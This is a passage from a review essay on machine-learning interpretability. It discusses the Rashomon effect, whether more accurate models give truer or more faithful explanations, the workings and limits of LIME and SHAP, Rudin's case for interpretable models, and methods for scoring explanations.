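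The effect can occur even with few variables. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, starting from different random weights each time. Training stopped when no small change to the weights reduced the error further. The 100 runs reached 32 different solutions, which had about the same test error but gave different pictures of the data. He also found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training cases for a decision tree could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error.

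The error formula limits how much such models can disagree about outputs. If the outputs of two models are each typically within 0.1 of f, they are typically within 0.2 of each other. The models can still disagree strongly about questions that accuracy doesn't settle, such as which of two correlated variables matters. And when the noise is large, models with nearly equal errors may not be close to f. In the example y = 0.2x + noise, the best model has an error of 1.00 and a model that ignores *x* has an error of 1.04. An analyst who treats every model within 5 percent of the best as equally good can't tell from these models whether *x* matters.

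*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made equivalent predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important variables, and in 8 percent they shared none of the three. The models differed more often when one used trees and the other was linear. Even when two models differ, both explanations can be correct, because each describes its own model.

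Analysts can get the explanation they want by choosing among models that predict almost equally well. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk "explanation hackability". The paper measures it by finding the variable that the most near-best models rank among their top few, then calculating the share of near-best models that rank it lower. If that share is 40 percent, an analyst who would prefer not to mention the variable can report one of those models with hardly any loss of accuracy.

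*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li 2020) discusses a study in which Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin examined a set of almost equally accurate models of which offenders will commit further crimes. The models that relied less on race relied more on criminal history. Someone defending a risk score could present a model that hardly relies on race, but this wouldn't show that race is unimportant in the data.

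One remedy is to study the whole set of good models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) summarizes several ways to do this. An analyst can report the lowest and highest importance that a variable has in any good model, or the distribution of its importance across good models and altered versions of the data. Breiman suggested averaging over many models, and cited a study of toxic chemicals in which an average of many four-variable regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one.

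### Truth, faithfulness and stability

Researchers testing whether accuracy improves explanations need a way to score them, and different groups have scored different properties. An explanation may be true of the world, faithful to the model or stable when the data change, and it can have one of these properties without the others. For the model 10x₁ − 9x₂, reporting the coefficients 10 and −9 is perfectly faithful to the model but badly wrong as a description of the world. A method that always names the first variable in alphabetical order is perfectly stable but uses no information about the model or the world.

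The error formula links accuracy to truth, because a model with lower error is closer to f. But it gives no reason to expect accurate models to be easier to describe faithfully. One can describe an inaccurate model as exactly as an accurate one, and the inaccurate model may well be simpler.

Stability is less directly related to truth. Hancox-Li argues that it matters when people want explanations to reflect real patterns, and not only the workings of one model. If several independent methods give the same result, it is wrong only if all of them have failed, and three such methods that each fail 20 percent of the time will all fail only 0.8 percent of the time. But models trained on the same records are not fully independent. Accurate models of the pneumonia data would probably all share the asthma pattern, so their agreement would be weak evidence about its cause. Disagreement is more informative,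 since two contradictory accounts can't both be true of the world.

### Experiments on stability and faithfulness

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, found that explanations improve as accuracy rises. They used 25 real datasets and eight combinations of a model and an explanation method. They lowered the models' accuracy by training them on smaller and smaller shares of the training data. At each size, they drew 200 bootstrap samples, trained the models on each, and recorded how the explanation method ranked the variables. On average, the methods' scores for the stability of their rankings and for what the paper called "trueness" both rose with accuracy.

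The trueness score is the share of the 200 samples that produced the most common ranking of the top three variables. Liu and Udell reason that the true ranking can't turn up more often than the most common one, so this share is an upper limit on how often the method finds the true ranking. That is correct, but the method may find it far less often. A method that put the same three wrong variables first, in the same order, every time would score a perfect 1. The trueness score, like their other score, therefore measures consistency rather than truth.

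Their design also changes two things at once, because smaller training sets make models less accurate and make any estimate vary more from sample to sample. In the example y = 0.2x + noise, going from 10,000 cases to 1,000 triples the uncertainty of the slope, from 0.01 to about 0.03, but raises the prediction error by only about 0.1 percent. The smaller samples could therefore have made the explanations less stable regardless of the models' accuracy.

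Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, found no association between how accurately a model predicts and how stable its ranking of important variables is. They split each dataset at random 100 times, keeping the training share fixed, trained the models on each training set, and measured how much the lists of most important variables overlapped between repeats. They tested 14 ways of ranking variables, from regression coefficients to SHAP. On a given dataset, the more accurate methods were not generally more stable, and a given method was not reliably more stable on the datasets where it predicted better. On one genetic dataset, the rankings from shuffling variables in a random forest overlapped by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other method scored below 0.3.

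These results are compatible with Liu and Udell's. More data can improve both a model and its explanation, so accuracy and stability rise together when a researcher adds data. With the same amount of data, a more accurate method does not necessarily give a more stable explanation. Gan and colleagues had a modest number of datasets, and their results varied widely, so they could have missed a weak association between accuracy and stability. But they would probably have found a strong one, which analysts would need in order to use accuracy as a sign of stability.

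Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, examined explanations of individual predictions. They applied LIME, a version of SHAP and a method that removes one variable at a time to three kinds of model on 32 datasets. Among other things, they measured faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1, by changing the inputs and checking whether the model's output responded as the explanation implied. Faithfulness was only weakly related to accuracy, and sometimes more accurate models had less faithful explanations. In cases where all three models were right, the average faithfulness of SHAP was 0.57 for the least accurate group of models and 0.28 for the most accurate.

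The accurate and inaccurate groups contained different datasets, so this doesn't show that accuracy harms faithfulness. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the datasets matters more than accuracy, and point out that datasets with many variables tended to produce more complicated explanations. Their settings may have added to the problem, because they fitted each SHAP explanation to 200 altered copies of a case, too few to separate the effects of the 1,776 variables in one dataset. The weak relationship is still roughly what one would expect if faithfulness depends on how hard a model is to describe and not on how well it predicts.

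### Experiments with photographs

Photographs allow explanations to be compared with something outside the model, because people can mark where the object is. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues trained seven neural networks to identify 200 categories of bird and to detect kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, in photographs. Four explanation methods scored every pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer. The researchers judged these scores by their AUC, which here is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area has a higher score than a random pixel outside it.

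The more accurate networks tended to have better explanations. Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and explanation quality ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 for the birds and from 0.67 to 0.79 for the trees, depending on the explanation method. These are the bird results for two of the four methods:

| Network | Share of birds identified | AUC, Guided GradCAM | AUC, BackPropagation |
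|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.5% | 0.508 | 0.521 |
| SqueezeNet | 61.4% | 0.678 | 0.676 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.5% | 0.622 | 0.657 |
| VGG-11 | 71.7% | 0.526 | 0.591 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| DenseNet | 76.4% | 0.649 | 0.710 |
| Inception-V3 | 76.5% | 0.662 | 0.661 |

Much of the bird correlation comes from AlexNet, the least accurate network, whose explanations were little better than guesswork. Without it, the four correlations fall to between about −0.5 and 0.2. The tree correlations rest on small differences in accuracy, since the best network classified 106 of the 108 test photographs correctly and the worst classified 100. Jia and colleagues point out that the most accurate network need not have the best explanations. Inception-V3 identified the most birds, but ResNet-50 had better explanations with all four methods.

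Better evidence comes from following each network through 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and explanation quality were positively correlated for every network, every explanation method and both sets of photographs. An untrained network has not yet learned to use the bird at all, so it makes sense that accuracy and explanation quality both improve during training. The correlation supports the idea that a very inaccurate network will have poor explanations, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two accurate networks.

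Later work found the opposite pattern among more accurate networks. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared networks with maps of the image regions that people found important for recognizing objects, and ranked the networks by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among networks more accurate than one called DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same pattern with a second set of human maps. The decline may not have appeared in Jia and colleagues' study because its seven networks belong to older designs, most of them less accurate than DenseNet.

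Networks can become more accurate without agreeing less with people. When the researchers rewarded networks during training for relying on the same regions as people, both agreement and accuracy rose. For one network, agreement rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent of the level that people reach with each other.

However, an explanation can be true even if it differs from the one people would give. Water behind a bird does help to predict its species, so a network that uses the water may have found a real pattern. An explanation that highlights the water would then be faithful to the network but score low on agreement with people. Falling agreement shows that networks increasingly rely on different evidence from people, but not that the evidence is false.

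### An experiment with a known answer

Researchers can directly measure how true an explanation is if they create the data themselves. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* because they had noticed business researchers treating explanations of a model as evidence about the world, for example about what makes customers leave. They reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5 percent treated explanations this way. In the leading journals, the figure was 16.1 percent.

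They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of variables, the strength of their correlations, and the number of curved and joint effects. For each dataset they searched several families of models for the most accurate one, explained it with SHAP and LIME, and compared the explanations with the process that generated the data. A direction score measured how often an explanation was right about whether changing a variable would raise or lower the outcome. A strength score measured how closely the explanation's ranking of the variables matched the true ranking, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated one.

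Both methods did well on average but badly on some datasets. SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases, and so did LIME's direction score, which is close to what guessing would achieve. An analyst with real data wouldn't know whether their dataset was one of these.

To test the effect of accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained less accurate models on the same datasets by changing the settings and the amount of training data. They sorted the models into four bands, from 70–75 percent accurate to 85–90 percent. SHAP's direction score rose by an average of 0.104 from one band to the next, or about 0.3 from the lowest band to the highest. This result is the clearest experimental support for Breiman's view, because they scored the explanations against the true answer and compared models of the same data.

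Models with similar accuracy could still give different explanations. For each dataset, the researchers also took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other. In one dataset with 20 variables, the same variable ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Correlation between variables harmed the explanations most, as the example 10x₁ − 9x₂ suggests.

Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for explanations to match the world. Their experiment fully supports "insufficient" but only partly supports "necessary", because they kept the amount of noise fixed, so a less accurate model of the same dataset was further from the truth. They infer that low accuracy is strong evidence that a model has failed to represent the process, but this doesn't follow when the noise is large. The model with a slope of 0.2 predicts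 only 3.8 percent of the variance, yet it represents its process almost perfectly.

They also found that SHAP's ranking of the variables was usually closer to the true one when the ten best models for a dataset ranked the variables similarly, with a correlation of 0.79. Agreement about the predictions was almost unrelated to the ranking's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.09. So agreement between models on a ranking can be good evidence that the ranking is true, at least when the models have access to all the relevant variables. It would be weaker evidence in the kidney simulation described earlier, where the researchers left diabetes out of the inputs, because any accurate model would probably have relied on insulin prescriptions instead.

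### When better prediction means better explanation

So far, the comparisons have mostly been between models with the same inputs. Adding an input can improve the predictions and spoil the explanation. Suppose a drug has no effect on an illness, but both the drug's side effects and the illness send people to a clinic. Let *x* be the dose and *y* the severity of the illness, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the number of clinic visits, measured from its average, be

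z = x + y + noise

where the noise also has variance 1. Knowing only the dose, the best prediction of severity is 0, with a squared error of 1. Knowing the visits as well, the best prediction is

y ≈ 0.5z − 0.5x

with a squared error of 0.5. The second model halves the error. But its coefficient for the dose is −0.5, which makes a useless drug look helpful. The reason is that among people with the same number of visits, those on a high dose went partly because of side effects, so their illness tends to be milder. Statisticians call a variable like *z* a collider because two causal arrows meet at it.

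The error formula still holds in this example, but adding an input changes f. The second model perfectly matches the average severity for each combination of dose and visits. That relationship is useful for predicting how ill someone is, but not for learning what the drug does.

Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, asked what happens if the analyst chooses the inputs on causal grounds before comparing predictions. They simulated a treatment, an outcome and four other variables. One of the four affected both the treatment and the outcome, one only the outcome, one only the treatment, and one was a collider. To estimate the treatment's effect without bias, an analyst must include the variable that affects both and leave out the collider. Mistakes about the other two make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

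Scholz and Bürkner generated 28,800 datasets of 100 cases and fitted 60 models to each, for a total of 1,728,000 fitted models. The models used five different sets of inputs, three of which gave unbiased estimates. Within each set, the models differed in their mathematical form, such as the assumed shape of the outcome's distribution. The researchers then checked whether, among models with the same inputs, those that predicted better also estimated the treatment's true effect more accurately. The table gives the share of datasets in which they did, as a range across the simulated conditions.

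| Type of outcome | Unbiased inputs | Biased inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Has only a lower limit, such as a waiting time | 95–99% | 59–79% |
| Lies between two limits, such as a proportion | 63–94% | 51–93% |

The lowest figures for unbiased inputs came partly from conditions where most estimates were already too accurate to improve much. The contrast between unbiased and biased inputs was sharper when the treatment had no effect. With unbiased inputs, the models that predicted better wrongly showed an effect about 5 percent of the time, the expected rate, or became less likely to show one. With biased inputs, they became more likely to show one or did so nearly every time.

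Under these conditions, Breiman's advice works well. An analyst who has the right inputs but doesn't know which formula to use can choose the one that predicts best, and will usually get a better estimate of the effect as well. But this supports a narrower rule than "predict first", because the analyst needs part of the causal explanation before comparing formulas. Scholz and Bürkner tested only fairly simple regressions and one arrangement of causes. They did not test whether analysts can use accuracy to choose between sets of inputs that all give unbiased estimates, which they consider one of the most important questions to study next.

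An analyst can't use test error to tell which inputs are safe, since in the drug example the wrong ones give a lower test error. The analyst has to know from some other source that the illness and the side effects cause the clinic visits.

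## Whether explanations fitted after training describe the model

Checking an explanation against a trained model should be easier than checking it against the world, because anyone who has the model can run it on any input they like, while nobody can look up the process that generated, say, a set of hospital records. It has still proved hard, partly because people who ask how much an input "contributed" to an output can mean several different things.

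### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output at a time. A curve looks nearly straight close up, so a model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply around a single input. Suppose a black box has labelled an online message as being about atheism. LIME explains the label in four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the message, each with a random selection of its words deleted.
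2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, with more weight for copies that are closer to the original.
4. Pick a few words and fit a simple additive formula that predicts the black box's outputs from which of these words a copy still contains.

The explanation is the list of chosen words with their coefficients. If deleting "Posting" lowers the probability of atheism from 0.9 to 0.4, and would lower it by the same amount whatever other words were present, then "Posting" gets a coefficient of 0.5. In general, LIME chooses the simple model

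ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

Here f is the black box, x is the input, and G is a family of simple models. L measures how badly a simple model g reproduces the black box's outputs near x, πₓ gives nearby copies more weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ lists which words it still contains, and D is its distance from the original. Their Ω simply forbids formulas with more than a set number of words.

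The user has to choose σ, which sets how far "near" extends, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose a model takes one number, x, and outputs x³, and the user wants to explain its output at x = 0. If the weighted copies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best-fitting line has a slope of 3s². The slope is 0.03 when s = 0.1, so the input seems hardly to matter, but it is 3 when s = 1. Both lines correctly summarize the model, but over different ranges.

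Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an explanation that can only point to patches of the picture will miss the reason. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no simple additive formula will describe it well, although LIME can report how well the formula fits the altered copies. In a first test, they trained small readable models that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 percent of those words.

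The atheism example comes from a real classifier that sorted messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right about 94 percent of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words, then tried both on websites about the two subjects:

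| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers scored higher on the test messages, but people with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after seeing a few LIME explanations of each. Others improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. So an explanation can expose a fault that the usual accuracy test misses, even if it leaves out most of what the model does.

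### SHAP and the problem of absent inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. The share of input *i* is

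φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. If we reveal the inputs one at a time, φᵢ is the average change in the expected output when we reveal *i*, taken over all possible orders. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

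Lundberg and Lee showed that only these shares meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference being divided, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. But the proof takes v as given, and most models can't run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place.

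A small example shows how much this decision matters. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so an explanation has to divide the difference of 0.5 between the two inputs.

One option is to fill in the absent input from a randomly chosen case, whether or not that case matches the known input. Researchers call the resulting shares interventional or marginal. The other option is to draw only from cases that match the known input, which gives conditional shares.

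| Known inputs | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. If we know that x₂ is 1 and draw x₁ at random, the model outputs 0 half the time. If we draw x₁ from cases where x₂ is 1, it always outputs 1. There are two orders in which to reveal the inputs, so each share is an average of two movements:

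- Interventional: x₁ gets (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and x₂ gets (0 + 0)/2 = 0.
- Conditional: x₁ gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, and x₂ gets (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional shares show which inputs the model uses, while the conditional shares show how informative each input is about the output. An applicant who suspects that a bank's model uses her postcode needs the interventional shares, because the conditional shares can give the postcode credit merely for being correlated with income. But computing interventional shares, like computing partial dependence curves, requires running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. This is harmless here but may not be with a complicated model.

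Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but they suggested assuming that the inputs are independent to simplify the calculation, which leads to the interventional version. The two versions measure different things and both are still in use, so a reader may not know which one a chart labeled "SHAP" shows. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the interventional one. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that the conditional version is very sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive attributions.

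This ambiguity disappears when inputs are independent, but other problems remain. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. Suppose there are two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.1, so the output is 0.3. If we knew only one of them, we would expect an output of zero, because the other is zero on average. Each input therefore gets half the output, 0.15. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't show which input to change. Adding 1 to x₂ would raise the output by 3, while adding 1 to x₁ would raise it by only 0.1.

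### Rudin's argument

The best-known case against post-hoc explanation is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Rudin wants people who make decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment to use inherently interpretable models instead.

She writes that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything a black box computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must differ from the black box in some cases. If it agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a judge who doesn't know which cases those are has little reason to trust it.

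An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe the model, because it can reproduce them from the wrong inputs. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In American data both are correlated with race, so a rule based on race alone could predict such a model's outputs fairly well. A defendant who read "the model rates you high-risk because you are black" would be misled about what the model computes.

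Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to assess defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores and found that race still mattered after controlling for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the true effect of age is a curve, a straight line will miss part of it, and a race term can account for some of the missing part. COMPAS may therefore depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, though outsiders can't settle this while the formula stays secret.

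Her other main argument is that people often gain nothing from the black box. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin sets it against a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted as well as black boxes on the contest's data, and one of the interpretable models won a prize.

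Rudin attributes such results to the Rashomon effect, in which many models are nearly equally accurate. A large set of such models is likely to include a simple one. In another of her examples, readability improved accuracy. Her team was predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading its models, which helped it find and correct errors in the data. This reverses Breiman's order of work, since the team had to understand its models before it could reach the best predictions.

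She admits that good interpretable models take more skill and computing time to build. She proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Her argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations that give an output for every input, such as a small tree fitted to a large network. It doesn't apply to statements like "This model never uses x₂", which leaves out nearly everything about the model but can be completely correct. The 90 percent problem has a partial remedy, since anyone who can run both the black box and the explanation can check whether they agree about the defendant in question. This check doesn't solve the problem in the race example, because the two would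 agree about most defendants and still use different inputs.

How often interpretable models match black boxes in accuracy is an empirical question. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful variables, such as age and number of arrests. For photographs, she cites networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and add up the similarities. Her colleagues built these from ordinary networks, and they were about as accurate as the originals.

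### Zerilli's defence and a compromise

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli accepts that explanations of neural networks are often incomplete and sometimes don't match the network's real calculations. He argues that they can still be good enough for deciding whether a decision was justified. We already accept explanations like these from people. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives two or three reasons, such as protecting a park, and residents can judge whether those reasons are good without knowing what happened in the councillors' brains.

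In his view, an explanation often needs only to be brief enough for the person affected to understand and to let people predict the system's outputs much better than chance. Predictions test whether the stated reasons were really at work, because the same reasons should lead to the same decision again. Prediction is not enough on its own, because someone could run a copy of the system and predict its behaviour perfectly without learning anything about why it behaves that way.

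One of Zerilli's examples comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and no husky did. They showed the classifier's answers for 10 new photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Zerilli points out that people can see that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf without knowing the rest of the calculation.

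In response to the race example, he agrees that citing race would be misleading if the model really used age and criminal history. But if race accurately predicted the scores, he thinks the explanation would still be valuable, because it would show that age and criminal history are correlated with race, partly because of discrimination.

That is useful to someone asking who receives high scores, but much less so to someone trying to change them. If a court ordered the company to remove race from its model, no score would change, because the model never included race. The explanation also would not predict well for unusual people, such as a black defendant of 60 with no criminal record. Zerilli could meet both objections by requiring an explanation to predict what the model would do if someone changed one input and left the others alone. The race explanation would fail that test. This requirement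 would bring his account close to Woodward's, but it is a much stricter standard than beating chance on ordinary cases.

Zerilli acknowledges that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. People repairing a malfunction must know how the system works internally. If a model relies on a strange correlation that nobody can interpret, people may know the model's reason and still be unable to say whether it is a good one.

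Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, suggests using readable models and post-hoc explanations together. Reading a model doesn't tell us everything about it. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small datasets that give almost the same regression line but look completely different when graphed, so someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from. Post-hoc methods can add information that a formula doesn't display, such as which training cases influenced it most or what change would reverse a decision. If the model is readable, people can also check the explanation against the formula. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone who has only a black box, which is the situation that worries Rudin.

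### Maps that survive without the network's knowledge

Researchers have also tested explanation methods directly. For photographs, many methods produce a saliency map, a feature attribution that scores each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. Maps from simpler gradient methods changed, but maps from some other methods, including the Guided GradCAM used in the bird experiment described earlier, barely changed.

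A second test, which Leblanc illustrates with handwritten digits, compared a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on random labels, which had no chance to learn what a zero looks like. Both produced similar saliency maps for the same picture of a zero. In a related example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges. A map that outlines the dog looks convincing, but a program that had learned nothing about dogs could also outline one.

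Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that meaningless maps can easily pass this test. They also found that after the upper layers of a network are scrambled, the parts that were strongly active before often keep a strong influence, so even a faithful map may change only partly. Although a map that doesn't change at all is still good evidence against a method, a large change is weak evidence for it.

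### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed people who use explanations at work and compared popular explanation methods on the same models. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and the interviewees had no principled way to choose between them. One of the paper's measures is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If one method's top three are age, income and debt, and another's are age, debt and occupation, the share is two-thirds. A stricter measure, which counts only shared inputs with the same rank, gives one-third because only age has the same rank in both.

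In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. According to SHAP, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes, but according to Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one, it counted in favour.

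Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. In the copying model, the two versions of SHAP disagree about x₂, although both are correct. But a doctor who receives one of these charts without being told which question it answers could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which first appeared in 2022, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible kinds of model, a class of attribution methods can be no better than random guessing at telling whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. The result covers methods with two properties. Their scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

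It is easy to see how this can happen. Take two models with a single input that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Output of model B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Models A and B both have an average output of 2.5, and both output 3 when the input is 3. Each model has only one input, so that input's SHAP value is the whole difference, 0.5. Yet raising the input to 4 raises A's output to 4 and lowers B's to 1. Someone who took the positive SHAP value to mean that raising the input raises the output would be wrong about B.

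The theorems describe what can happen with flexible models, not what usually happens. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues described earlier, SHAP was generally right about the direction of effects, though not on every dataset. A simple alternative for this question is to run the model with an input of 4. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then testing that directly. This often requires many runs, but it avoids misinterpreting a score.

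Errors need not be accidental, since people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Scoring explanations by nearest neighbours

Researchers need a way to decide which of many conflicting explanations to believe. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence that its method worked, and one in seven tested its method on users.

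A common way to score an explanation is to alter the inputs it ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. Rawal and colleagues object that this favours methods that work in a similar way. LIME, for example, chooses the formula that best fits the model's outputs for altered copies of an input, so it will score best by design if the score measures fit to the same kind of copies. The altered copies may also be unlike any real case.

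Their own score, AXE, uses only real cases. To score an explanation of one patient's diagnosis:

1. Take the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, for example glucose and age, and ignore the rest.
2. Find the patients most similar to this one on those inputs alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to guess its output for this patient.
4. Check whether the guess is correct.

A method's score is the share of correct guesses over all patients. The reasoning is that if glucose and age drive the model's output, patients with similar glucose and age should get similar outputs. For the diabetes prediction with five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and a plain gradient method 0.4.

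Rawal and colleagues then used ten models that they knew based their decisions on a protected attribute such as race or sex. They compared explanations that correctly named this attribute with explanations that named an irrelevant input. AXE rated the correct explanations higher for all ten models, with scores between 0.955 and 1, against 0.68 to 0.77 for the wrong ones. Two older scores based on altering inputs favored the correct explanations for seven and three of the models, respectively. This is good evidence that AXE can detect when an explanation names the wrong input, at least when that input isn't closely correlated with the right one.

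When it does, AXE can fail. In the copying model, patients with the same x₂ always have the same x₁ and therefore the same output. An explanation that names x₂ as the only important input would get a perfect AXE score, although the model never uses x₂. AXE also picks the top inputs by the size of their scores and ignores the signs, so reversing every sign in an explanation would leave its AXE score unchanged. AXE therefore can't settle whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients was right about body mass index.

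### Turning explanations into predictors

In September 2026 Selbæk and Hammer proposed a test that does use signs and sizes. If an explanation describes how each input affects the output, one should be able to add up the effects and recover the model's predictions:

prediction = average output + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Each c is a curve that gives the effect of one input. Partial dependence gives such curves directly. To get them from SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer computed SHAP values for many training cases, sorted the cases into 20 groups by the value of an input, averaged that input's SHAP values in each group, and joined the averages into a curve. They did not adjust the curves to improve the predictions, because a flexible program could then make up for a bad explanation.

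They tried this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of black box, and measured how much of the variation in the black box's outputs each predictor reproduced on new cases. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. SHAP scored 0.798, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. LIME scored low largely because its estimated effects were too small, and its score rose to 0.762 when the researchers rescaled its curves. When they shuffled each SHAP curve so that the effects no longer matched the right input values, SHAP's score fell to −0.416.

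They used damaged explanations to test other scores as well, much as Adebayo and colleagues had used damaged networks to test saliency maps. A sound score should rank an intact explanation above a damaged copy. Theirs did so 96.7 percent of the time, about as often as the best established score. Two scores that rate explanations higher for concentrating on a few inputs ranked the intact one higher only about a third of the time, because random damage often makes one input stand out. Concentration on a few inputs is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

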